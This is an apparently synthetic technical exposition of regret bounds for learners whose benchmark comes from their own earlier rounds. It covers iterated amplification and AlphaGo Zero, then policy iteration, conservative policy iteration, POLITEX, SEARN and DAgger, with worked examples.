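# Regret guarantees when the benchmark is produced by the learner's own earlier rounds

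## Regret, and three benchmarks to measure it against

In machine learning, regret is a learner's total shortfall against a benchmark over a series of decisions. A regret guarantee is a theorem that caps this shortfall, often without any assumption about where the data come from. In the standard theory, the benchmark is one fixed rule or the best of a fixed set of rules. In some training methods, however, the learner's previous version helps produce the benchmark for the next version, so the benchmark changes during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and so do self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades. Regret theorems can still apply to such methods, but the value of low regret depends on the benchmark.

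### Static and dynamic regret

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A person, a program and a trained neural network all count as policies. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $V(\pi)$, is how well it does by the standard that matters, such as the expected sum of rewards or the share of games it wins. $V$ always means this true value. Training often has to rely on a measured value instead, which is the score a judge gives and can differ from the true value.

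Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player pays the squared difference. No strategy can keep the total payment small against every possible adversary, so the size of the payment alone is a poor measure of skill. Orabona instead compares it with what a comparator would have paid on the same numbers. ("Comparator" is the technical word for a benchmark.) If $x_t$ is the learner's decision in round $t$, $\ell_t$ the loss function for that round and $u$ the comparator, then after $T$ rounds

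$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

Static regret uses the single $u$ that does best over all the rounds. Dynamic regret lets the comparator change from round to round, so $u_t$ replaces $u$ in the second sum. In its strictest form, each $u_t$ is the best decision for round $t$.

Suppose the numbers are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the player first guesses 0.5, then in each later round guesses the average of the numbers so far. The guesses are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.33, and the squared errors are 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.44, which total 1.69. The best single guess, 0.5, would have given a total of 1.00, so the static regret is 0.69. A comparator that can change its guess each round would have guessed every number correctly, for a total of 0, so the dynamic regret is 1.69.

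The theory is mostly about how regret grows with the number of rounds, and four rounds show little of that. Orabona proves that the averaging strategy never has static regret above $4 + 4\ln T$, whatever numbers the adversary picks. This bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds and about 59 after a million, so the regret per round goes to zero. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is called sublinear. An algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret is called "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because the total may well keep growing.

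Dynamic regret is harder to control because an adversary can make it grow linearly. The positive results therefore depend on how far the comparator moves, usually measured by path length, the sum of the distances between consecutive comparators. For convex losses on a bounded set, Orabona shows that standard gradient descent has sublinear dynamic regret as long as the path length grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Combining several gradient methods extends this to any path length that grows more slowly than $T$.

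These bounds are awkward to use when the learner itself moves the comparator. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that learns by imitation. The loss in each round depends on the situations the robot's own actions have just led to, so nobody can know the path length in advance. It might grow linearly if the robot jumps between very different policies. It might also be zero if the robot returns the same policy every time, even a bad one, so a benchmark that has stopped moving doesn't show that the learner is performing well.

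### The human standard and its ceiling

Winning at Go is easy to define, but nobody can state in full what it takes to "be a good personal assistant". This is the running example in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarises a training scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A developer could train a policy to maximise an objective that comes close, but that policy may still be disastrous.

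Using a human as the benchmark avoids having to write down the objective. A competent human who wants the client's affairs to go well already weighs the many things a written objective would leave out, and "do at least as well as that person would" fits on one line. The human has to be well-motivated as well as competent, because a brilliant assistant who secretly works for someone else can't serve as a benchmark for safety.

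The standard also appears in practice. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, includes the aim that Claude should "help people in the way that a good person would".

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. The agent can ask a mentor, who need not be optimal, what to do. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. The goal is sublinear regret with a sublinear number of questions, so that the agent gradually learns to manage alone.

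That definition gives the mentor its own run through the world, which matters a good deal for moving benchmarks. Plaut and colleagues illustrate why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Some definitions of regret compare the agent's policy with the mentor's only in the states the agent has reached. By those definitions, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

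The drawback of using a human as the benchmark is that training from a human can limit how good the learner becomes. Low regret relative to a human rules out doing much worse than the human and leaves the learner free to do better. But a learner that copies a person has no examples of anything beyond that person's ability, and a learner that a person grades gets reliable grades only where the person can tell good work from bad. One human cannot run the security of a large computer network, for example, and probably cannot tell by watching whether someone else is running it well. This limit is serious if the capabilities of AI systems "come to rival or exceed our own", as Anthropic expects may happen.

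Christiano's scheme keeps the human and adds trained copies of the human as assistants. A copy is no cleverer than the original, but it runs faster, and many copies can run at once. The human can give one copy the client's meeting schedule and another the client's budget, then combine their answers. The hope is that the human and the copies together decide better than the human would alone. They should also still pursue the human's goals, since each copy does its small task as the human would.

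### One round, and three things to compare it with

The scheme alternates between amplification, which turns a policy into a slower but better decision-maker, and distillation, which trains a fast policy to reproduce that decision-maker's outputs.

In AlphaGo Zero, amplification is search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by a network that suggests promising moves. Distillation then trains the network to predict directly what the search will choose. The network "chases this moving target", as *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* puts it, because a better network also improves the search it is trained to predict.

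Write $H$ for the unaided human and $A_t$ for the model after round $t$, with $A_0$ trained to imitate $H$. Round $t$ is then

$$B_t = \text{Amplify}(H, A_{t-1}), \qquad A_t = \text{Distill}(B_t).$$

$B_t$ is the teacher in round $t$. The human in the formula stays the same and only the helpers change, but they change fast. If the human has two helpers and distillation loses nothing, the teacher in round 1 does the work of three people, the teacher in round 2 the work of seven, and the teacher in round 10 the work of 2,047.

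Three different policies can now serve as the benchmark. The starting benchmark is $H$. The current benchmark is $B_t$, which is new in every round. If the sequence $B_1, B_2, \dots$ approaches some policy $B_\infty$, that policy is the limit benchmark. With values in place of losses the signs swap, and the three regrets after $T$ rounds are

$$R_{\text{start}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(H) - V(A_t)\big],$$

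$$R_{\text{cur}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(B_t) - V(A_t)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{lim}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(B_\infty) - V(A_t)\big].$$

$R_{\text{cur}}$ is a dynamic regret whose comparator is the current round's teacher. The other two regrets have fixed comparators, $H$ and $B_\infty$. $H$ is available from the start, but $B_\infty$ is available only after training ends, if at all. For a human with assistants, the usual candidate for the limit $B_\infty$ is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised human who can ask questions of copies of the same arrangement.

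The process need not have a limit. If it does, the limit is a fixed point, a policy that a full round leaves unchanged. AlphaGo Zero would be at one if search no longer altered the network's move probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that when the loss is convex and changes continuously with the learner's own decision, achieving sublinear dynamic regret is equivalent to finding a fixed point, here a decision that is the best response to the loss it produces. This is hard in general, because an efficient method would also solve a class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

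The current and limit regrets differ by the distance the teacher still has to travel:

$$R_{\text{lim}}(T) - R_{\text{cur}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(B_\infty) - V(B_t)\big].$$

*On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of the same form for robots whose supervisor improves while they learn. Regret against the last supervisor is at most the regret against the sequence of supervisors, plus a term for how far the earlier supervisors' actions were from the last one's. If the supervisors converge, this extra term is sublinear. But the loss is the squared distance between the robot's action and the supervisor's, so a robot can have low loss by closely copying a bad supervisor.

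### Ten rounds, worked out

Let value range from 0 to 1, and let $H$ and $A_0$ both have value 0.50. In each of ten rounds, amplification adds 0.05 and distillation then loses 0.01. The first teacher has value 0.55, and the model that learns from it has value 0.54. In the second round the teacher has value 0.59 and the model 0.58, and after ten rounds the model is at 0.90. Regret to the current benchmark grows by 0.01 per round and reaches 0.10. A no-regret algorithm must avoid this linear growth, yet the model's value has risen by 0.40.

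Now suppose that each round of amplification lowers value by 0.02, perhaps because the human trusts a confident mistake from one of the copies and the next generation of copies learns it. Suppose also that distillation is perfect. The model then matches its teacher in every round, so its regret to the current benchmark is zero, but over ten rounds its value falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

Neither process has settled by round 10, so the table uses the last teacher, $B_{10}$, in place of the limit benchmark, much as Balakrishna and colleagues use the last supervisor.

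| | Amplification adds 0.05, distillation loses 0.01 | Amplification subtracts 0.02, distillation loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model, before and after | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| Regret to the starting benchmark, $H$ | −2.20 | 1.10 |
| Regret to the current benchmark, $B_t$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Regret to the last teacher, $B_{10}$ | 1.90 | −0.90 |

Only regret to the starting benchmark gets the direction right, and regret to the last teacher reverses it. The harmful process scores −0.90 because its early models were better than its poor final teacher, and the good process scores 1.90 because its early models were worse than its fine final teacher. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, in which a benchmark built from the learner's current position does not penalize the learner for how it got there.

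Regret against $H$ is not enough on its own, because it cannot distinguish steady progress from a stall. A model that jumped to 0.72 in the first round and then stayed there would also score −2.20. This regret is also hard to estimate on tasks that no unaided human can do or judge, which is where it would be most useful.

The relation between regret and progress is simple enough to write down exactly. Adding up the gains and losses of all the rounds gives

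$$V(A_T) = V(A_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(B_t) - V(A_{t-1})\big] - R_{\text{cur}}(T).$$

The middle sum is amplification's contribution, which is 0.50 in the good process and −0.20 in the harmful one. The model improves whenever this sum is larger than the regret. If regret is 0.01 a round, the model improves when amplification adds 0.05 a round but gets worse when it adds only 0.005. Low regret to a moving benchmark is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. A theorem that bounds $R_{\text{cur}}$ controls the last term but doesn't bound the middle sum.

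We therefore need a separate argument that the benchmark is good. In Go, the rules provide part of that argument, because every game ends with a winner and a search that trained the network toward bad moves would start to lose. A human with assistants has no comparable measure of success. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* instead assumes that amplification must preserve alignment, meaning that the amplified system still pursues what the human wants, and that at least some human experts must be able to keep improving by delegating to assistants. These assumptions are probably not sufficient, even together with safe distillation.

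## Policy iteration: improving on one's own last policy, 1960–2019

In one family of methods, each new teacher is provably at least as good as the last model. The first of these methods was policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. In each round, the learner works out how well its current policy does from every situation, then switches to whichever action looks best in each one. The evaluation and the switch together are the amplification step. Distillation loses nothing because the new policy is a table of actions.

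The theory models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the learner takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a next state, possibly at random. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the learner looks roughly 10 steps ahead, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ roughly 100.

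$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ is its average over starting states. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

### Exact evaluation

Howard's new policy $\pi'$ takes, in every state, the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$. This is the "greedy" policy. To see why it can't be worse than $\pi$, suppose the learner uses $\pi'$ for one step and then goes back to $\pi$. It gets $Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s))$, which is at least $V^\pi(s)$, because $\pi$'s own action was among the options. Now suppose it uses $\pi'$ for two steps before going back. The same inequality holds in the state where the second step begins, so the second switch can't hurt either. Continuing in this way, with $r_t$ and $s_t$ the rewards and states that $\pi'$ produces from $s$,

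$$V^\pi(s) \le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2)\big] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s).$$

The leftover term $\gamma^n V^\pi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, and the rest is the value of $\pi'$.

If no state offers a better action, the policy is optimal. Until then, each round raises the value of at least one state, so no policy repeats. A finite problem has only finitely many policies, so the process must reach an optimal policy, which is its limit benchmark.

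Policy iteration can take many rounds to reach an optimal policy. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed problems in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states, even though nothing is random and no state has more than two actions. The successive policies follow the pattern of a binary counter. With a 30-bit counter, the problem has 3,549 states and the learner goes through about a billion policies, each better than the one before.

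Howard's method can be slow because it changes every state at once, choosing each new action using values that the other changes will make obsolete. A rule that changes only the state with the largest gain and then re-evaluates takes a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem. The construction that makes Howard's method slow has little bearing on ordinary discounting, because it sets $\gamma$ exponentially close to 1. For any fixed $\gamma$, Howard's method is also polynomial.

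### Evaluation with errors

In large problems the learner has to estimate $V^\pi$. If the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, it can be $\varepsilon$ too low after the better action and $\varepsilon$ too high after the worse one, so the learner may choose an action that is worse by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The new policy may repeat that mistake at every step, so a single round can lower the value by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

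Over many rounds the losses build up, but not without limit. Let $L_k$ be the largest shortfall from the optimal value, over all states, after round $k$. Looking one step ahead shrinks the old shortfall by a factor of $\gamma$, and the new errors add the one-round loss:

$$L_{k+1} \le \gamma L_k + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so eventually}\qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

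Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave this bound in 1996. It comes to $180\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $19{,}800\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves that the bound is tight, using an example with a row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In every state except the first, the learner can either move down one state without penalty or stay put and incur a penalty. Moving is always optimal, and the learner starts with the policy of always moving.

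In each round the evaluation is off by $\varepsilon$ in only two neighbouring states, too low in one and too high in the next. This is just enough to make staying look as good as moving in one state, and the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. The next round corrects that mistake but makes a mistake with a larger loss in the next state along. The learner starts at the optimum, but for $\gamma = 0.9$ its worst loss is $18\varepsilon$ after one round, $34.2\varepsilon$ after two and about $117\varepsilon$ after ten, and it approaches $180\varepsilon$, the most the theorem allows. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends the construction to a wider family of algorithms.

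These multiples are large compared with the values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.005.

The errors in this example are chosen to hurt the learner, but ordinary approximation errors can hurt it too. RL Theory's *From API to Politex*, a set of lecture notes, covers a learner with unlimited data whose value estimates are wrong only because its formula for them is too simple. On some problems, this learner switches between two policies forever, and every policy it produces has a loss proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Because the policies never converge, there is no limiting policy to use as a benchmark.

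Scherrer and Lesner address this by keeping the old policies. Their learner takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on back to the first, then repeats the cycle. In the row of states, a learner that wrongly stays put now incurs the penalty once instead of forever, because the next policy in the cycle moves on.

| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
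| Highest possible value, with rewards from 0 to 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Most that one round can lose | $18\varepsilon$ | $198\varepsilon$ |
| Eventual loss, using the last policy | $180\varepsilon$ | $19{,}800\varepsilon$ |
| Eventual loss, cycling through all past policies | $18\varepsilon$ | $198\varepsilon$ |

In exchange, the learner gives up Howard's original guarantee. A round of evaluating and improving this ever-longer cycle can lower the cycle's value, even if the evaluation is perfect.

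### Whose states count

The bounds above assume that the estimates are good in every state. A learner usually has data only from the states its own policy visits, and a lemma from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, shows why that is a problem. Define the advantage of an action as its gain over the old policy's usual behaviour, $\text{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Let $d_{\pi'}$ be the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later visits discounted. Then for any two policies

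$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[\text{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The performance-difference lemma states that the value of $\pi'$ minus the value of $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the advantages, measured under $\pi$, of the actions $\pi'$ takes. To prove it, we sum $\gamma^t\left(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\right)$ along a trajectory of $\pi'$. The expected value of the term in parentheses, given the state and action at time $t$, is the advantage of that action. All the $V^\pi$ terms in the sum cancel except $-V^\pi(s_0)$, so the expected sum is the value of $\pi'$ minus the value of $\pi$.

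The new policy's gain or loss relative to the old one depends on the old policy's advantages in the states the new policy visits. With exact evaluation, the greedy policy is no worse than the old one whichever states it visits, because its advantage is at least zero in every state. With estimates, it matters a great deal which states it visits. Suppose a delivery robot has always taken the north road, where its estimates are excellent, and greatly overestimates the value of the south road, where it has never been. Its average error on its own data is tiny, but the greedy policy sends it south, where its gain or loss depends entirely on states for which it has no data.

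A learner can also miss an improvement because it lacks data. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. With 50 states, a learner that starts at the left-hand end and picks actions at random needs more than $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, every advantage it estimates from its own experience is zero, so the estimates give it no basis for changing its policy.

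### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's answer to the first of these problems is to take small steps. Their method, conservative policy iteration, doesn't replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$. It mixes them:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

At each step the learner follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. If $\alpha$ is small, the learner spends nearly all its time in states that $\pi$ would visit, so the data collected under $\pi$ remain reasonably representative.

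To state the improvement bound, Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, which puts them between 0 and the largest possible reward $R$. Let $g$ be the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the states that the *old* policy visits, a quantity the learner can measure before it changes anything. Then

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(g - \frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

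The first term is the gain if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The second is a penalty for the change in visited states. It grows with $\alpha^2$ rather than $\alpha$, so for any positive $g$ a small enough step improves the policy. The right-hand side is largest at $\alpha = (1-\gamma)g/4R$, which guarantees an improvement of at least $g^2/8R$.

The steps are very small. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $g = 0.04$, the formula gives $\alpha = 0.001$, so the new policy differs from the old one in about one decision in a thousand. The guaranteed gain is 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a full switch left the distribution of states unchanged, it would gain 0.4.

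The method stops when it can't find a policy whose advantage is clearly positive. Let $\theta$ be the accuracy of this search. With high probability, every update improves the policy, and the method stops within $72R^2/\theta^2$ rounds, or 720,000 for $R = 1$ and $\theta = 0.01$. At that point no policy has an advantage of $2\theta$ or more, averaged over the states the learner visits.

That still doesn't make the final policy good, because an optimal policy may visit other states. Kakade and Langford bound the remaining loss by

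$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\theta}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_{\pi}(s)}.$$

The last factor is a coverage ratio. If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends 10% of its time in a state where the learner spends 0.1%, the ratio is at least 100. If the learner never visits that state, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the learner can restart from a spread-out set of states that its designer chooses, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The guarantee of steady improvement applies to average performance over those restart states, so an update that raises the average may not help from the state where the real task begins.

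The training algorithm TRPO began as an approximation to conservative policy iteration, according to *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Yin and colleagues, 2021). TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, and its successor PPO follows the same principle. Lazić and colleagues describe such algorithms as mostly heuristic, so the theorem above doesn't automatically apply to them.

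### Competing with a fixed policy

Conservative policy iteration limits the change from one policy to the next. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) instead bounds the learner's regret against the best fixed policy over the whole run. The learner knows the transition probabilities. The rewards may change at every step, and an adversary may choose them, but the learner sees the full reward function after each step.

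The obvious approach uses an expert-advice algorithm, which keeps a weight on each of several options and shifts weight towards the ones that have produced high rewards. Its static regret to the best single option is sublinear whatever the rewards are. With 4 actions in each of 20 states, treating every policy as an option would require about a trillion weights.

Even-Dar and colleagues run a separate algorithm in each state to choose among the actions available there. The payoff for action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$, the value of taking that action and then following the learner's current policy $\pi_t$.

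This looks circular because the payoffs in one state depend on the algorithms in all the other states, which are still learning. A poor current policy is also a poor basis for judging an action, because the action's value is calculated as if that policy made every later choice.

The performance-difference lemma gets around the difficulty. Take any fixed policy $\pi$ as the benchmark and let it play the part of the "new" policy, with $\pi_t$ as the "old" one. The average then runs over $\pi$'s states. Since $\pi$ doesn't change, neither do those states, and the sum over time can move inside the average. In the discounted version, which is simpler than the original,

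$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi) - V(\pi_t)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(Q^{\pi_t}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,\pi_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $Q^{\pi_t}(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. The sum inside the brackets is the regret of the expert-advice algorithm in state $s$, and that regret is sublinear for any sequence of payoffs, including one that the learner itself brings about. An average of sublinear regrets is sublinear, so the learner's total regret to $\pi$ is sublinear too.

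The argument works for every fixed policy. In the notation of the previous section, $\pi$ could be the unaided human $H$, or the limit benchmark $B_\infty$ if there is one, provided $\pi$ acts on the same states and actions as the learner. The theorem therefore bounds exactly the regrets that low regret to the current benchmark does not bound. It guarantees that bad rounds become rare or mild enough for the average shortfall to vanish, but not that each round improves on the last.

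The original version measures average reward per step and has to allow for the mixing time $\tau$, which is the time the world takes to settle after each change of policy. The largest term in the bound on the shortfall per step is $4\tau^2\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, even though the method runs an algorithm in every state. However, the constants are large. With rewards from 0 to 1, $\tau = 10$ and four actions, the largest term is 0.47 after a million steps and 0.047 after a hundred million.

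### POLITEX

Ten years later Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *POLITEX*, took the argument to learners that don't know how the world works and have to estimate values from experience. POLITEX runs its current policy for a while, estimates that policy's values, and adds the estimate to all the earlier ones. With values written as rewards instead of costs, the next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat Q_j(s,a)\Big),$$

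where $\hat Q_j$ is the estimate from round $j$ and $\eta$ sets how sharply the policy favours the leading action.

Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.8, and the estimates are right for four rounds. In the fifth, the worse action is overestimated at 1.2. Ordinary policy iteration switches to it at once. POLITEX uses the totals over all five rounds, 5.0 and 4.4, so with $\eta = 1$ its probability of taking the better action falls only from 0.69 to 0.65. Lazić and colleagues point out that the same update also picks the policy that does best on the newest estimate minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so it is also a way of taking small steps.

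POLITEX's regret to any fixed policy is at most of order $T^{3/4}$ plus $2\varepsilon_0 T$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the evaluation error that remains even with unlimited data because the learner's formula for values can't represent the true values exactly. This bound guarantees that POLITEX is a no-regret algorithm only when $\varepsilon_0$ is zero. Otherwise, the bound on average regret per step approaches $2\varepsilon_0$ as $T$ grows.

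Lazić and colleagues later improved the first term to $\sqrt T$, assuming that the true values are linear in features the learner knows. Ignoring constants, this lowers the term from about 31,600 to 1,000 after a million steps. They did this by bounding the error in the running average of the estimates, where errors from different rounds can partly cancel, instead of the error in each estimate.

Averaging also helps with discounted rewards. RL Theory shows that with averaging, evaluation errors contribute at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the loss. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $200\varepsilon$, compared with $19{,}800\varepsilon$ for ordinary policy iteration. But the learner outputs one of its past policies at random, and the quality of this output converges more slowly than in ordinary policy iteration.

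The experiments are consistent with this account but small. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried POLITEX on simulated networks of four and eight queues, where it did about as well as least-squares policy iteration when both had well-chosen settings, though the older method got worse as its policies became greedier. On the video game Ms Pacman, POLITEX scored higher than the standard algorithm DQN, in three runs of each. A learner can also get such guarantees without expert-advice algorithms by retraining on pooled data from all its rounds, as Ross and Bagnell showed in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014).

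### What the guarantees take from the world

All these theorems assume a true reward. The learner may use its own policy to estimate what an action leads to, but the rewards come from outside the learner, as they do for search-based teachers in board games. If a judge supplies the rewards instead, the theorems hold only for value as the judge measures it.

Suppose the judge never changes and its reward is within $\delta$ of the true one for every state and action. Then every policy's measured value is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value, so the policy with the best measured value falls short of the true optimum by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, however many rounds it took to find. The condition is strict because it covers actions that nobody has tried yet. The argument fails if the judge changes along with the learner.

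The methods also require accurate evaluation, but they differ in where they need it. Howard's greedy step needs small errors in every state. Conservative policy iteration can work with small average errors over the states the current policy visits. POLITEX needs accuracy in the benchmark's states, which the learner may seldom see. Neural networks are not guaranteed in general to meet any of these requirements. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the standard guarantees hold in "tabular or near-tabular regimes", where the learner can store something close to a separate value for each state. The paper introduces two variants, RPI and CRPI, that restore guarantees of this kind for arbitrary classes of value functions.

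The original analysis of POLITEX assumes that every policy the learner might produce explores all the features its value estimates depend on. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state can violate this assumption. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) replaces it with the weaker assumption that the learner has one policy known to explore well. The learner then alternates between running that policy and running the one it is evaluating.

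The regret bounds of Even-Dar and colleagues and of POLITEX also assume that the influence of the starting state fades at some common rate under every policy. The Heaven or Hell problem violates this assumption because one early action determines everything that follows. The effects of actions must also stay fixed over time. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004), in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, the first version of the 2009 work, found that the problem becomes computationally hard when these effects can change along with the rewards.

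Finally, the learner has to observe its state. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, relax this requirement by treating the last few observations and actions as the state, and they extend the POLITEX analysis to that case. The error from cutting off the history shrinks exponentially with the length of history the learner keeps. Their result assumes that old information loses its relevance at a steady rate. That would not hold for a personal assistant whose client mentioned a nut allergy once, a year ago, since the allergy would still matter.

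## Imitating a fixed teacher and surpassing it, 2009–2026

Policy iteration needs a reward, whereas imitation learning needs only a teacher who knows how to perform the task, which is often all anyone can provide. The teacher is also the benchmark, and it stays the same in every round. The situations the learner meets change, because they depend on its own earlier actions.

$\pi_E$ denotes the teacher, and $h$ is the number of decisions in one attempt at the task. $T$ is still the number of training rounds. The reward for each decision lies between 0 and 1, and $V(\pi)$ is now the expected undiscounted total over the $h$ decisions.

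### Cloning, and a gradual handover

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The learner trains on many recordings of the teacher performing the task to predict the teacher's action in each state. Suppose the clone disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the teacher visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that over $h$ decisions, the number of mistakes can grow as $h^2\varepsilon$ rather than $h\varepsilon$, because one mistake can take the clone into states that the teacher never visited. The clone has no training there, so it may go on making mistakes until the end.

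In an example by Kääriäinen, a learner predicts a sequence of yes-or-no outputs, each from its own previous output. During training the previous output is always correct, but in use a slip reverses every later output until another slip reverses them back. With 100 outputs and a slip probability of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at each, the learner makes 4.7 mistakes on average. If each slip affected only one output, the average would be 0.1.

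An early remedy was SEARN, a method that Daumé III, Langford and Marcu (2009) introduced in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, which lets the learner take over from the teacher gradually. It suits tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech, where each label may depend on the labels before it. A program that reads the correct labels from the training data can serve as the teacher. New sentences come without labels, so the learner eventually has to predict labels without the teacher.

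SEARN's first policy is the teacher. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy, tries the alternatives at each decision, and lets the current policy finish the sentence to measure the loss that follows from each alternative. It then trains a classifier to pick the alternative with the lowest loss, and mixes the classifier into the current policy with a small weight $\beta$, as conservative policy iteration does.

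After $k$ rounds, the teacher makes any given decision with probability $(1-\beta)^k$. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives the theoretical settings as $\beta = 1/h^3$ and at most $2h^3 \ln h$ rounds. For a sentence of 20 words, $h = 20$, so $\beta$ is 1/8,000 and the limit is about 48,000 rounds. After that many rounds, the teacher makes about $1/h^2$ of the decisions, or one in 400. The chance that it makes any of the 20 decisions is just under 5%, so SEARN can drop the teacher with little loss in performance. The final policy is provably not much worse than the teacher, as long as the classifiers do well.

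SEARN usually starts from an excellent policy that it can't keep, so it takes small steps to limit the decline in performance rather than to secure an improvement.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), drops the slow handover and instead changes which states the teacher labels.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the teacher's states and actions, as in cloning.
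2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, mistakes included.
3. The teacher labels every state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the learner keeps whichever of its policies does best in a validation test.

To see why this works, treat each round as one round of an online learning problem. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be a loss that is at least 1 whenever $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher in state $s$. The loss function for round $t$ is the average of this loss over the states that the learner's current policy visits:

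$$\ell_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_t}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

The learner's own loss in round $t$ is then $\ell_t(\pi_t)$, its error on the states it brings about itself. A bound on static regret gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi_t) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi)}_{\varepsilon} \;+\; \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

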